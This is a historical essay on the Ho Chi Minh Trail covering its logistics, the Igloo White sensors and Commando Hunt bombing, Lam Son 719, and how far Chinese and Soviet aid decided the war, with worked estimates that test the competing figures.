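In December 1963 the party leaders concluded that the Viet Cong could not win alone and that whole PAVN units would have to go south. These units needed more ammunition than porters could carry, so in 1964 engineers began building truck roads on a huge scale, using Chinese and Soviet machinery. The first complete PAVN battalion went down the Trail that year, and two regiments of the 325th Division followed. By 1965 about 80,000 labourers were at work and could build roughly three kilometres of road a day in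 good weather.

The builders covered the roads with gravel and laid logs across soft ground to keep trucks from sinking. In 1968 the CIA estimated that Group 559 had 20 bulldozers, 11 graders, three rock crushers and two steamrollers. These were very few machines for a network of several thousand kilometres, so people must have done most of the work by hand.

Supplies also went by river. Workers half-filled steel drums with food, fuel or ammunition, floated them down the Kong and Bang Fai rivers, and caught them downstream with nets and booms. Porters carried fuel until engineers laid a pipeline from Vinh, the main depot in southern North Vietnam. The pipeline reached Laos early in 1969 and the approaches to the A Shau Valley by 1970. Small pumps pushed petrol, diesel and kerosene through the same plastic pipe. The pipelayers eventually built 5,000 kilometres of line and delivered more than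 270,000 tons of fuel, or about 90,000 truckloads.

### The relay system

Group 559 divided the Trail into stretches of 50 to 80 kilometres and put each under a headquarters called a binh tram, or military station. By the end of 1970 it had 27. Binh Tram 31 ran the stretch south from the Mu Gia Pass, a main crossing into Laos. It had two battalions of engineers, two of truck drivers, one of anti-aircraft gunners and one of guides, as well as infantry, storekeepers, radio operators, three surgical teams, a quarantine unit and a repair workshop.

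Each truck shuttled between two stations instead of driving the whole route, and workers at each station moved the cargo to another truck. This took time, but drivers travelled the same stretch every night and learned to drive it with little or no light. If a truck broke down or a bomb destroyed it, the next station to the north sent a replacement, and a station further north replaced that one. The shortage moved back up the line to North Vietnam, which could get new trucks from its patrons.

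Soldiers on foot stopped at smaller stations about a day's march apart, which provided food, a place to sleep, medical care and a guide to the next station. Each guide needed to know only one day's walk, so a captured guide could reveal little of the route.

### Rain and concealment

Rain from about May to September washed out many roads, so Group 559 moved most of its cargo in the dry months, and troops in the South lived through the wet season on what it had stored for them. The swollen rivers carried some supplies, and better road surfaces later kept more trucks moving in the rain.

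From 1966 trucks travelled almost entirely at night. Drivers left soon after dark and began looking for a place to hide at about three in the morning. Some caves were large enough for a truck to drive in, unload and turn round. In the jungle workers tied treetops together over the road. They built bridges just below the surface of streams and hid floating bridges by day. They buried telephone lines or hung them in short spans that cast less shadow.

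According to the website Vietnam Veterans for Factual History, soldiers marched in groups about 100 yards apart. When an aircraft came over, they stepped off the path and stood still or lay down without firing. They changed the leaves on their camouflage several times a day to match the plants around them.

Engineers also built bypasses so that drivers could avoid damaged stretches. By a Vietnamese count, there were 576 kilometres of bypasses and 275 kilometres of main road at the end of 1967. Group 559 later opened a more southerly route into Laos, skirting the Demilitarized Zone, to avoid the heavily bombed passes.

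### How fast the Trail grew

American estimates of how many people went south in the early 1960s are higher than later figures. The later figure for 1964 comes from the PAVN's official history, translated as *Victory in Vietnam* (2002), and those for earlier years probably come from Vietnamese records too.

| Year | American estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5,843 | 4,000 |
| 1962 | 12,675 | 5,300 |
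| 1963 | 7,693 | 4,700 |
| 1964 | 12,424 | 9,000 |
| 1965 | About 24,000 | Not given |
| 1966 | 48,000–90,000 | Not given |

The Americans had little evidence in these years of how many soldiers were going south. They used prisoners' statements, aerial photographs and reports from small teams who watched the roads. Late in 1967 they began to overhear station radio operators in North Vietnam reporting each group of soldiers that passed, and their estimates became much better. The CIA put the total for 1966 to 1971 at more than 630,000 soldiers.

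It is harder to compare figures for the Trail's size, because the two sides often counted different things.

| | Vietnamese figure | American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck roads, 1966 | Not given | 1,000–1,300 km |
| Truck roads, end of 1967 | 2,959 km | Not given |
| Staff, 1965 | 24,000 soldiers | 6,000 porters and 80,000 labourers |
| Staff, 1968 | Not given | Up to 43,000 |
| Supplies, 1964 | 20–30 tons a day | Not given |
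| Supplies, dry season of 1965 | Not given | 90 tons a day |
| Supplies, 1970 | 40,000 tons | About 25,000 tons a year, 1966–71 |

The 1965 staff figures differ mainly because the Vietnamese one leaves out civilian labourers. American estimates of supplies also conflicted. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought 30 trucks a day were using the Trail in the dry season of 1965, but watchers at the Mu Gia Pass counted only 2,294 between December 1964 and May 1965, or about 13 a day. Some trucks used other passes, and the watchers must have missed others.

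Hanyok puts the whole network at 9,000 to 14,000 kilometres of roads and trails in about 1973. The historian John Prados, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts it at about 19,000. Both figures include footpaths, which nobody could count accurately from the air. The direct distance from the depots in the North to the battlefields was only about 900 kilometres.

The last row compares two different quantities. The official history counts what Group 559 carried in 1970. The CIA estimated what entered South Vietnam, which was 100,000 tons of food and 50,000 tons of ammunition in six years. The difference between them is roughly

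throughput = cargo loaded − cargo lost − cargo used on the way

where throughput is the tonnage that reaches the end of a supply line. If each of 43,000 staff ate 0.7 kilograms a day, they used about 11,000 tons of food a year. The official history puts losses in 1970 at 3.4 per cent, or about 1,400 tons. Subtracting both from 40,000 leaves about 27,600 tons, close to the CIA's yearly average. This is a rough check, since the staff may have bought or grown some of their food and the CIA's average covers other years.

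The blog Weapons and Warfare reports that 1.5 million tons were carried over the whole war, of which just over 500,000 reached South Vietnam. At the 1970 rate, Group 559 would have needed more than 37 years to carry that much. If the total is right, most of the cargo must have moved after American bombing of Laos ended in 1973.

### From Haiphong to a unit in the South

Soviet ammunition that landed at Haiphong in the dry season of 1970 would have gone first by rail and truck to Vinh, about 300 kilometres south. Shipments from China would have come by rail through Hanoi. This was the safest part of the journey because the Americans were not regularly bombing the North that year.

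Trucks then took the crate through the Mu Gia Pass to Tchepone, a crossroads town in Laos. Hanyok puts the journey from the northern depots to Tchepone at 250 to 400 kilometres and four to seven days. That is about 60 kilometres a day, which fits one binh tram's stretch a night. Another 500 kilometres of road ran south from Tchepone, so at the same speed a crate going all the way to the area where Laos, Cambodia and South Vietnam meet would have needed another eight or nine nights, or 12 to 16 in all.

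At the last station, workers hid the crate in a depot near the border. Porters or boats carried it into South Vietnam when a unit needed it, which could be months later if the crate was part of the wet-season stock.

A long relay could work only if very little was lost at each stage. If the official loss rate of 3.4 per cent is right, 966 of every 1,000 crates arrived, which over ten stages means a loss of about a third of one per cent at each. If each stage had lost 5 per cent, only about 600 would have arrived. The official historians had reason to understate losses, and American pilots claimed to have destroyed far more trucks than the official rate suggests.

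Soldiers usually took longer. In 1959 a party of PAVN code specialists walked for two months to reach central Vietnam. Nguyen Ky Phong, quoted on the website Psywarrior, says the journey took six months between 1959 and 1964 but less than a month by 1970. The shorter time probably applies to soldiers who rode in trucks, because a loaded man could hardly walk 30 kilometres a day through mountains for a month.

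### Deaths on the Trail

Estimates of casualties among soldiers going south vary widely. MACV claimed that 20 per cent or more became casualties through air strikes, disease or exhaustion. Interrogations of about 300 prisoners suggested less than 15 per cent, and other estimates were 3 to 5 per cent. If 630,000 soldiers set out between 1966 and 1971, these rates would mean anything from 19,000 casualties to 126,000 or more. Many of these casualties would have been sick men who recovered. MACV had an interest in showing that the bombing worked, so its figure is probably too high.

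None of these estimates separates hunger from the other causes, but hunger was a danger because soldiers could not carry enough food for the march. At 0.7 kilograms of rice a day, a soldier who walked for six months would have eaten about 126 kilograms. He depended on the stations for food, and in the early years there were few of them and porters had to supply them. The forest was also malarial, and a sick man who fell behind his group had to rely on the medical staff at the next station.

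As many as 10,000 of the people who ran and repaired the Trail died. After the war Vietnam built a cemetery for them that covers about 16 hectares.

The Laotians who lived along the route had no say in any of this. Many belonged to small highland groups who burned patches of forest to plant crops, and the smoke made it harder for pilots to see. Some worked on the roads. Officials in Washington and at the American embassy in Vientiane restricted air strikes partly to protect villagers, but in 1969 alone aircraft dropped 433,000 tons of bombs and other ordnance on Laos. That was about 144 kilograms for each inhabitant, nearly two-thirds of the amount dropped per person on South Vietnam in the whole war. Much of it fell on the thinly populated south, where the amount per person was far higher than the average. American aircraft also sprayed about 1.8 million litres of herbicide on the Laotian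 part of the Trail, including a type that kills rice. Many of the bombs did not explode, and they have killed Laotian farmers and children ever since.

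## Why bombing did not close the Trail

American aircraft attacked the Trail through four dry seasons between 1968 and 1972, with the help of new sensors, computers and night-flying gunships. Their crews claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. Supplies still reached the South, because Hanoi could send more to make up for its losses and its forces there could fight with very few supplies.

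### How much the bombers had to destroy

Interdiction means attacking a supply line in order to reduce its throughput. If I is the tonnage loaded, d the share that bombing destroys and c the tonnage used on the way, the earlier sum for throughput becomes

throughput = I(1 − d) − c

The campaign fails as long as this exceeds N, the amount that the forces at the far end need. To keep them supplied, the sender must load at least

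I = (N + c) / (1 − d)

*The Air War in Southeast Asia* (Gilster 1993), by an Air Force economist who analysed the campaigns during the war, gives American intelligence estimates for the dry season of 1970–71. Between 10 October and the end of April, an estimated 61,000 tons of supplies entered Laos from North Vietnam, and 7,000 tons reached South Vietnam and Cambodia. The Trail had 40,000 to 50,000 staff. At 0.7 kilograms each a day, 45,000 people would have eaten about 6,400 tons over those 203 days. The southern forces needed some 35 tons a day from the Trail, or 12,800 tons a year, and most of it had to arrive in the dry months.

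N and c therefore add up to 19,200 tons. With 61,000 tons on the way, the bombers had to destroy more than 69 per cent of the cargo to leave the communist forces in the South short. If they destroyed more, Hanoi could load more cargo, as the table shows.

| Share destroyed | Tons Hanoi must load | Tons destroyed | Tons arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 50% | 38,400 | 19,200 | 12,800 |
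| 75% | 76,800 | 57,600 | 12,800 |

The bombers destroy three times as much cargo in the third row as in the second, but the southern forces receive the same amount. So a rising count of destroyed cargo does not show that a campaign is working.

Hanoi had cargo to spare because the Soviet Union and China supplied it. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst whose work appears in Nalty (2005), *The War against Trucks*, estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the Trail.

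### Igloo White

By 1966 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, about a barrier to stop men and supplies from moving south. They proposed mines and sensors across Vietnam and Laos. The Marines began the part in Vietnam but never finished it. The Air Force built the part in Laos, and its sensor system became known as Igloo White.

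Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the sensor system worked. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors in strings of five or six beside known roads. One type, the Acoubuoy, came down on a camouflaged parachute, caught in a tree and picked up sound with a microphone. The most common type buried itself in the ground and detected vibrations, leaving visible only an antenna that looked like a weed. The batteries lasted a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacement sensors.

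The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so converted airliners circled near the Trail day and night in eight-hour shifts to relay them. Small single-engine planes later took over this job.

About 400 Air Force personnel worked at the centre. Its two IBM computers held a map of the Trail and the position of every sensor. If two sensors 500 metres apart went off two minutes apart, a convoy was moving at about 15 kilometres an hour and would be five kilometres further on in 20 minutes. The analysts also had to recognise false alarms from thunder, rain and frogs.

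Controllers then directed waiting planes to attack predetermined points along a string as trucks passed through it, according to CHECO (2020), an Air Force project that wrote histories of the war during the war. The crews could not see the trucks, so they used weapons that covered a whole area. Some people in the Air Force doubted this technique, called Commando Bolt. One general, Slay, said nobody could prove "that we killed a single truck" with it. The AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with cannon and night-vision equipment, was much better at destroying trucks, but it mostly found them with its own instruments.

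The North Vietnamese learned to recognise aircraft that were dropping sensors by their dive, which was shallower than a bomber's. Soldiers then searched for the sensors and destroyed them. The searches sometimes went wrong. In one recording that the Air Force played to a Senate committee, men chop down a tree to reach a sensor, and the tree falls on them. The North Vietnamese also drove animals along the Trail to set off the sensors, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool a type that detected people by smell. They may also have played recordings of truck engines.

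The system's worst weakness was that it could monitor only roads the Americans already knew about. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the Trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, told his commander that much of the equipment had probably come part of the way on unknown roads. He thought sensors could have detected the build-up if there had been far more of them and reconnaissance had found most of the routes, but that this would have taken too many lives and too much money.

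Nalty estimates that the surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft another $450 million, and running the system about $200 million a year. Flying the attacks cost far more than running the system. Gilster estimates that the aircraft lost, bombs dropped and flights made between October 1970 and June 1971 cost $1.1 billion. Even if bombing accounted for all 54,000 tons of supplies that entered Laos that season and did not come out, the Americans spent about $20,000 to stop each ton.

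### Seven Commando Hunt campaigns

When President Johnson stopped the bombing of North Vietnam in November 1968, aircraft began bombing Laos instead, in a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered campaigns took place in the dry seasons, when most supplies moved. Gilster gives these official estimates.

| Campaign | Dates | Attack flights a day | Tons entering Laos | Tons reaching South Vietnam and Cambodia | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged |
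|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 1968–April 1969 | 423 | 45,000 | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| III | November 1969–April 1970 | 319 | 54,000 | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| V | October 1970–April 1971 | 304 | 61,000 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| VII | November 1971–March 1972 | 216 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Campaigns II, IV and VI took place in the wet seasons, when there was little to attack. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) reports that some of the more important stations on the Trail moved only 22 tons a day in June 1970 and seven in July. American fighter-bombers flew 14,400 attacks in southern Laos from June to September that year, half as many as in the same months of 1969, while B-52 flights more than doubled to 2,400. The CIA judged that the bombing had destroyed few supplies.

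Between the first and third campaigns, claims of trucks hit rose by two-thirds, and the tonnage getting through more than doubled. Hanoi had put more into the Trail, and the bombers had stopped a smaller share of it. The bombers seem to have done much better in 1970–71. Part of the improvement was probably real, because the Air Force had gone from two gunship flights a day in the first campaign to eleven. But the claims of trucks hit and the estimates of tonnage getting through are both open to doubt.

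The Air Force claimed 10,000 trucks for 1969–70. Gilster reports that only about 60 per cent of the trucks hit were out of action, which gives 6,000. The CIA put effective losses in that dry season at 24 a day, or about 4,300 in all. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also had a rule that cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would leave 2,500.

The claim for 1970–71 is even harder to believe. It works out at about 99 trucks a day, when intelligence officers thought 500 to 1,000 were moving each night. If the claim were true, the Trail would have lost 10 to 20 per cent of its moving trucks every night, and its whole fleet of 2,500 to 3,000 about seven times over in a season. Senate staff noted that the claims exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The Air Force later cut the total by 1,500.

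The historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defends the Air Force's claims of trucks destroyed in Laos. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. Nalty gives imports of fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. If 60 per cent of the claims were real losses, North Vietnam lost 3,600 trucks in the first campaign and 6,000 in the third, which fits Mark's argument, but 12,000 in the fifth, which is twice a year's imports. Hanoi ordered many more trucks in 1971, but it was preparing an invasion, and most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion began.

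The throughput estimates came largely from the same sensors. Analysts counted trucks entering Laos through a few mountain passes and leaving it by many smaller roads. If they missed a larger share of the trucks leaving than of those entering, they would have counted some trucks that got through as destroyed. The tanks that reached South Vietnam in 1972 suggest that they did miss some vehicles leaving.

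People who had worked on the war gave very different estimates of the share of cargo that got through. Thayer thought more than two-thirds of it reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, who ran Air Force intelligence in Saigon in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. The next table applies these estimates, and the 3.4 per cent loss rate in the PAVN's official history, to the 61,000 tons of 1970–71, allowing 6,400 tons for the staff's food.

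| Estimate | Share destroyed | Tons arriving |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence, from Gilster | 78% | 7,000 |
| Thayer | Under 23% | Over 40,700 |
| Keegan | 10–15% | 45,500–48,500 |
| PAVN official history | 3.4% | 52,500 |

Only the first figure is above the 69 per cent that the bombers needed. The others describe different years or the war as a whole, and 1970–71 may have been an unusually bad season for Hanoi. The PAVN's figure is probably too low, but Thayer and Keegan worked for the American side and had no obvious reason to understate the bombing's effect.

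The bombers failed to destroy more partly because they were predictable. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Air Force's control centre in Saigon during the fifth campaign, complained that they hit the same narrow points on the roads every year, so the North Vietnamese knew where to put their repair crews and guns. In the cases the Americans could measure, roads stayed closed for a median of 15 hours. Trucks also used the late-afternoon gap between the day patrols leaving and the night patrols arriving.

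Better planning would have helped only a little. Gilster used weekly figures from the fifth campaign to estimate how much each kind of attack reduced the flow. Adding 1 per cent to the attacks on trucks and stores increased the reduction by 0.57 per cent, while adding 1 per cent to those on roads increased it by 0.33 per cent. So the Air Force should have bombed roads less and trucks more. But with the gunships it had, the ideal mix would have saved less than $1 million of the $18.3 million these attacks cost each week.

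### Lam Son 719

On 8 February 1971, South Vietnamese troops launched Lam Son 719, an attempt to cut the Trail on the ground. According to the *Indochina Monographs*, a series of histories by former South Vietnamese, Cambodian and Laotian officers, the operation's target was Base Area 604 around Tchepone, where the North Vietnamese coordinated transport and storage. American planes and helicopters supported the attack, but no American advisers went into Laos with the troops, because Congress had barred them two months earlier.

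CHECO reports that the PAVN expected the attack and by early March outnumbered the South Vietnamese two to one. The South Vietnamese could not keep open Route 9, their road from the border, so helicopters had to bring in everything. Most units stayed in fixed bases on the hills. The PAVN surrounded and shelled these bases and fired on the helicopters as they came in to land. Some units reached Tchepone, but the withdrawal turned into a hasty retreat. By 24 March American aircraft had flown more than 8,500 fighter-bomber and 1,358 B-52 missions in support.

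The South Vietnamese reported 1,358 dead, 4,943 wounded and 1,089 missing, and lost about half of their tanks, artillery and armoured carriers. The PAVN had sent most of its traffic down Route 914, at the western edge of the area the attackers reached, where almost no ground troops interfered with it.

South Vietnam's military staff told President Thieu that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. That was more than all the supplies the Americans thought had entered Laos in three dry seasons, which came to 160,000 tons. American commands reduced the figure to about 20,000 tons, still a third of that season's total. Their estimate of over 13,600 PAVN dead was also doubtful. If two men had been wounded for each one killed, there would have been more casualties than PAVN troops in the battle.

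The operation reduced the flow for a time. Gilster points out that the PAVN had to use up supplies in the fighting and move others into the open, where aircraft could hit them. That may help explain why so little seems to have got through in the fifth campaign, but the extra gunships also made a difference, and nobody can separate the two effects.

Lam Son 719 was a six-week raid by part of the South Vietnamese army, so it does not rule out that a larger force could have held the route. General William Westmoreland, the American commander until 1968, later wrote that three American divisions and one South Vietnamese could have cut the Trail. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had thought a barrier across Vietnam and Laos would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. The plans differed, but Westmoreland's looks optimistic after Lam Son 719. A permanent garrison would also have depended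 on one exposed road for supplies, and the PAVN could reinforce quickly because its depots were nearby. Nalty thinks American losses would have been severe at a time when public support was already falling.

### Delay, labour and guns

Defenders of the bombing argue that it limited what Hanoi could do. Momyer, the former air commander, thought it put a ceiling on the number of troops Hanoi could support in the South. Thayer agreed that there was probably a ceiling, but thought it was "pretty high".

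There is some evidence that the bombing delayed Communist offensives. Communist rocket, mortar and artillery attacks in the South fell from an average of 216 a month in the first campaign to 138 in the third and 88 in the fifth, and the next great offensive did not come until March 1972. But Gilster found no link between the tonnage that arrived and the amount of fighting that followed. Attacks kept falling after the dry season of 1969–70, when the most supplies got through. Hanoi also had other reasons to wait, since it had to recover from its losses in the Tet offensive and American troops were leaving anyway.

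Gilster also suggests that bombing may have led Hanoi to launch the 1972 offensive earlier, before its stocks ran too low. If so, interdiction hastened an offensive that its defenders claim it delayed. Gilster could see no Hanoi records that would settle the question.

The argument about labour and guns is stronger. The Trail took up 40,000 to 50,000 people and 600 to 700 anti-aircraft guns that Hanoi could have used elsewhere. The CIA thought the wet-season operations of 1970 mattered mainly because they tied up labour and guns and made it harder to extend the Trail westward.

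Ground raids had a similar effect. In September 1970 about 5,000 Laotian irregulars took part in Operation Gauntlet, a series of attacks near the Trail. They captured or destroyed about 23 tons of rice and little more than a ton of weapons and ammunition, and 147 of the irregulars died. Hanoi had already sent about 8,000 more troops to southern Laos, mainly as a precaution against such attacks.

Many of the Trail's staff would have been there without the bombing, because thousands of kilometres of dirt road need drivers, storekeepers and repair crews. If a third of them were there because of air attack, which is only a guess, the bombing tied down about 15,000 people, more than one division. For most of the war the bombers aimed at trucks, but North Vietnam's patrons replaced those, so its own loss was mainly in people.

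The campaigns also tied down American resources. They cost more than $4 million a day in 1970–71, and gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry seasons. Gilster thinks the expense of the war was one reason the United States left.

### How little the South needed

The case against interdiction relies on the claim that southern forces needed very few tons a day. American intelligence put their total needs at an average of 240 tons a day between 1968 and 1972, of which 205 were food. The forces obtained about 80 per cent of the food in South Vietnam and Cambodia. Gilster says 35 tons a day had to come down the Trail, which equals their total needs minus food. Nine trucks carrying four tons each could deliver that.

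The figure of 35 tons a day is probably too low, because it leaves out the other fifth of the food, about 41 tons a day. If that food also came down the Trail, the real need was about 76 tons a day, or 27,700 tons a year. This is much closer to the CIA's separate estimate for 1966 to 1971, which averages 25,000 tons a year, two-thirds of it food. The Cambodian records also suggest that the CIA had set the needs of the far south too low.

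Even 76 tons would fill only 19 trucks. In 1970–71 the bombers would still have had to destroy 44 per cent of the cargo to bring deliveries below that level, about twice the maximum share in Thayer's estimate.

The official figures also do not fit together. From November 1968 to March 1972 the southern forces needed 35 tons of supplies a day, or 43,600 tons in total. During the four dry-season bombing campaigns 39,500 tons got through, but Gilster's figures imply that the southern forces had about 7,000 tons in stock when they invaded. Either another 11,000 tons arrived in the wet seasons, when the CIA found that very little was moving, or the Americans undercounted what got through. Gilster warns that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

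Hanoi could also reduce its need for supplies. If they ran short, its troops could avoid battle until more arrived, unless the Americans and South Vietnamese forced them to fight. Bombing could therefore reduce the fighting without bringing Hanoi closer to defeat.

This changed on 30 March 1972, when the PAVN invaded with tanks, heavy artillery and large formations. The Americans estimated that its forces needed at least 5,300 tons of supplies from the Trail and across the Demilitarized Zone in April and May, or 87 tons a day. Gilster's earlier figures left out vehicle fuel because the southern forces had so few vehicles, but an army with tanks needed fuel. The PAVN also could not slow down without losing the ground it had taken.

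It still did not run out of supplies overall. About 4,600 tons arrived in those two months, and existing stocks could cover the rest. But its units needed the right ammunition and fuel delivered to the right place while they were fighting, and aircraft over the battlefields could stop those deliveries much more easily than they could empty the Trail. The Americans also resumed bombing North Vietnam's railways and roads, and mined its ports. Nalty concludes that interdiction could succeed only when the enemy was also losing men and supplies in ground combat.

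When the PAVN fought another large conventional campaign in 1975, it again needed far more than a few truckloads a day, but American aircraft had stopped bombing the Trail about two years earlier.

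## How much outside help decided the outcome

By 1975 the PAVN had 1.2 million soldiers, four times as many as in 1964, and foreign-made tanks led its attack on Saigon. The historian William Duiker, whom Xiao and Zhang quote, found it hard to imagine Hanoi winning without its allies. *How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 study by RAND, an American research organisation that works for the US military, concludes that insurgents generally need outside support and sanctuary to survive.

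These writers ask whether the communists needed outside help to win. It is easier to show that outside help did not guarantee victory. France lost even though, by Zasloff's estimate, it received perhaps nine times as much aid from the United States as the Viet Minh received from China. South Vietnam also lost, although more than half a million American troops were fighting for it at the peak.

### What the patrons gave and what the Americans spent

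China's official history, which Xiao and Zhang cite, puts Chinese aid to Vietnam from the 1950s to 1975 at more than 20.36 billion yuan, of which 1.4 billion was interest-free loans. Chinese pledges to Hanoi for 1971 to 1974 come to about two-fifths of that total.

Xiao and Zhang put the total, including the cost of Chinese troops in North Vietnam, at over $20 billion at the exchange rates of the time. This looks far too high. The official rate was about 2.46 yuan to the dollar until late 1971 and a little under two by 1975, so the aid excluding troops, 20.36 billion yuan, was worth between $8 billion and $11 billion. To bring the total to $20 billion, the troops would have had to cost about as much as all the other aid combined.

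Soviet aid is harder to add up. According to Vietnamese records, Chinese aid was 17 per cent larger than Soviet aid in 1971. If the Vietnamese figure for Chinese aid matches China's own figure of 1,746 million yuan, Soviet aid that year was about 1.5 billion yuan, or $600 million. But 1971 was one of China's most generous years, and by the late 1960s the Soviet Union was supplying most of Hanoi's military aid, so it may have given as much as China or more over the whole American war.

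Jeffrey Record, an American military analyst, listed the weapons that each country sent, and RAND reproduces his figures.

| | China, 1964–75 | Soviet Union, 1965–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Small arms | 1,923,000 | 131,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 64,530, including mortars | 711 |
| Aircraft | 160 | 340 |
| Tanks | 560 | 400, sent later |
| Anti-aircraft missile batteries | None listed | 90 |
| Radars | None listed | 165 |

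The Soviet list is incomplete, and the Chinese list contains at least one mistake. The Chinese list gives 1,707,000 artillery shells for the whole period, but China sent 1.8 million in 1965 alone. Deliveries through 1973 add up to 14.7 million, and the lower deliveries of 1974 and 1975 would add roughly another 2.2 million. The correct total is probably 17,070,000, with a digit lost in copying.

The table also shows why a single total for each country would mean little. China sent huge numbers of simple weapons, while the Soviet Union sent fewer but much more expensive ones. Vietnam says it fired 5,880 missiles. At the $100,000 each that Soviet advisers quoted, those cost nearly $600 million, as much as the estimate for all Soviet aid in 1971. Neither the yuan nor the rouble traded freely, so each government decided what its own goods were worth. The Chinese total also includes economic aid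 and goes back to the 1950s.

American military spending on the war is usually estimated at about $111 billion, ten to fourteen times the Chinese total. If Soviet aid was about as large as China's, the two countries together spent at most a fifth as much as the United States. In nine months of 1970–71, the United States spent $1.1 billion bombing the Trail, while China pledged Hanoi aid worth about $700 million for all of 1971.

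The difference in spending overstates the difference in effort between the two sides. American money paid for wages, fuel and bombers at American prices. Hanoi's patrons did not have to pay its soldiers or grow most of their food, and none of the totals include the work of the Vietnamese who fought and grew that food.

### What the Viet Minh did without a patron

The Viet Minh survived their first three years of war without a patron, and by the summer of 1949 France was negotiating with Ho Chi Minh's representatives. The Viet Minh could not destroy large French units or take the main cities, but they did not need a patron to survive, at least against an enemy that held back. France did not send conscripts to Indochina, and was still only threatening to do so in 1954.

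China affected the war before its weapons arrived. The talks of 1949 began to break down as Mao's armies neared the border and the Viet Minh could expect help. Zasloff thinks this kind of encouragement, together with diplomatic recognition, mattered at least as much as supplies. The timing of the breakdown supports him, but confidence could also harm the Viet Minh. In 1950 Giap published an essay arguing that the conditions for a general offensive now existed, because his forces were stronger than the enemy's, the enemy was exhausted and the international situation was favourable. He then lost three battles in the Red River delta.

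Whether the Viet Minh could eventually have won alone depends on how long France would have kept paying for the war. Zasloff suspects that French governments would have struggled to justify the expense while other empires were breaking up. If France had withdrawn for that reason, the Viet Minh would have won politically, by outlasting it, without a battle like Dien Bien Phu.

The American war is harder to judge. RAND agrees with Record that, without Chinese and Soviet aid, North Vietnam could at best have kept up a low-level insurgency. That seems right about the conquest of 1975, which needed tanks, heavy guns and fuel that the North could not make. But a low-level insurgency might still have made the Americans leave. Their withdrawal began after Tet, an offensive fought mostly with light weapons, and the communist forces in the South could keep fighting on a few dozen tons of supplies a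 day from the Trail. However, those light weapons were largely foreign too, and without Soviet missiles and the fear of China, the Americans could have attacked the North much harder.

### Eighty-nine insurgencies compared

RAND's researchers classified 89 insurgencies as government losses, government wins, mixed outcomes or still undecided. The government lost if the insurgents overthrew it, won their own territory or achieved some other dramatic political success. It won if it destroyed the insurgents' forces or political organisation, or prevailed politically without large concessions. State support could be anything from money and weapons to troops. Sanctuary was voluntary if the host state allowed it, even grudgingly, and involuntary if the host could not prevent it.

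The table leaves out the 19 mixed and 16 undecided cases.

| | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support that lasted | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| State support that ended | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Support only from non-state groups, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 | 50% |
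| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 19% |

Five of the 26 winning insurgencies had no state support, and three had no sanctuary. So neither kind of help was strictly necessary, though insurgents seldom won without it. Neither guaranteed victory, since eleven insurgencies lost despite having state support at some point, and fifteen lost despite having a sanctuary.

These counts fit Record's view better than some confident claims from the 1960s. Record calls outside help "a common enabler" of insurgent victories but no guarantee, and argues that it may be needed to turn superior will and strategy into victory. The American columnist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1963 that it was practically impossible to win against guerrillas with a privileged sanctuary, and Bernard Fall thought that every rebellion since 1945 had succeeded or failed according to whether its sanctuary served its purpose. Even before these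 counts, Zasloff had rejected such claims on the evidence of the French war.

The sanctuary figures may partly reflect other help, since a government that willingly shelters insurgents often arms them as well. RAND suggests that sanctuary may be a sign of this wider support. Involuntary sanctuary looks less useful in the study, but six decided cases are too few to prove it. Laos does not fit either category well. Its government could not expel the PAVN, yet the country was very useful to the PAVN because PAVN troops held the part they needed.

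RAND warns that its findings are correlations and that its researchers had to judge each outcome themselves. The table's 86 per cent figure for lasting support may also overstate how much that support helped. An insurgency that wins quickly gives its patron little time to leave, and a patron may leave because it can see that the insurgents are losing.

### Did patrons pick winners?

Patrons may also choose insurgents who were likely to win anyway. Suppose that, of 100 insurgencies, 50 are strong, with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and 50 are weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Patrons support 40 of the strong ones and 10 of the weak ones, but their help has no effect. On average, 25 of the 50 insurgencies with patrons would still win, compared with only 10 of the 50 without.

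In RAND's cases, insurgents with state support won 66 per cent of the time and those without it won 23 per cent. This gap is wider than the one in the example, so if the support made no difference, patrons would have to have been very good at picking likely winners.

Outside sponsors were not always good at picking winners. China trained Jonas Savimbi, an Angolan who founded the rebel movement UNITA in 1966, and sent it a few weapons while it was fighting Portuguese rule. Within about a year Egypt had replaced China as its main supporter. At least a dozen states eventually helped UNITA, including South Africa and the United States, but none did so consistently. Its rival, the MPLA, had the Soviet Union's full support and received tanks, aircraft and Cuban troops in 1975. The MPLA took power, and UNITA fought on until Savimbi's death in 2002. But the MPLA was already much stronger than UNITA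 before the tanks came, so we can't tell from Angola how much the outside help mattered and how much the MPLA's sponsors had simply chosen the stronger side.

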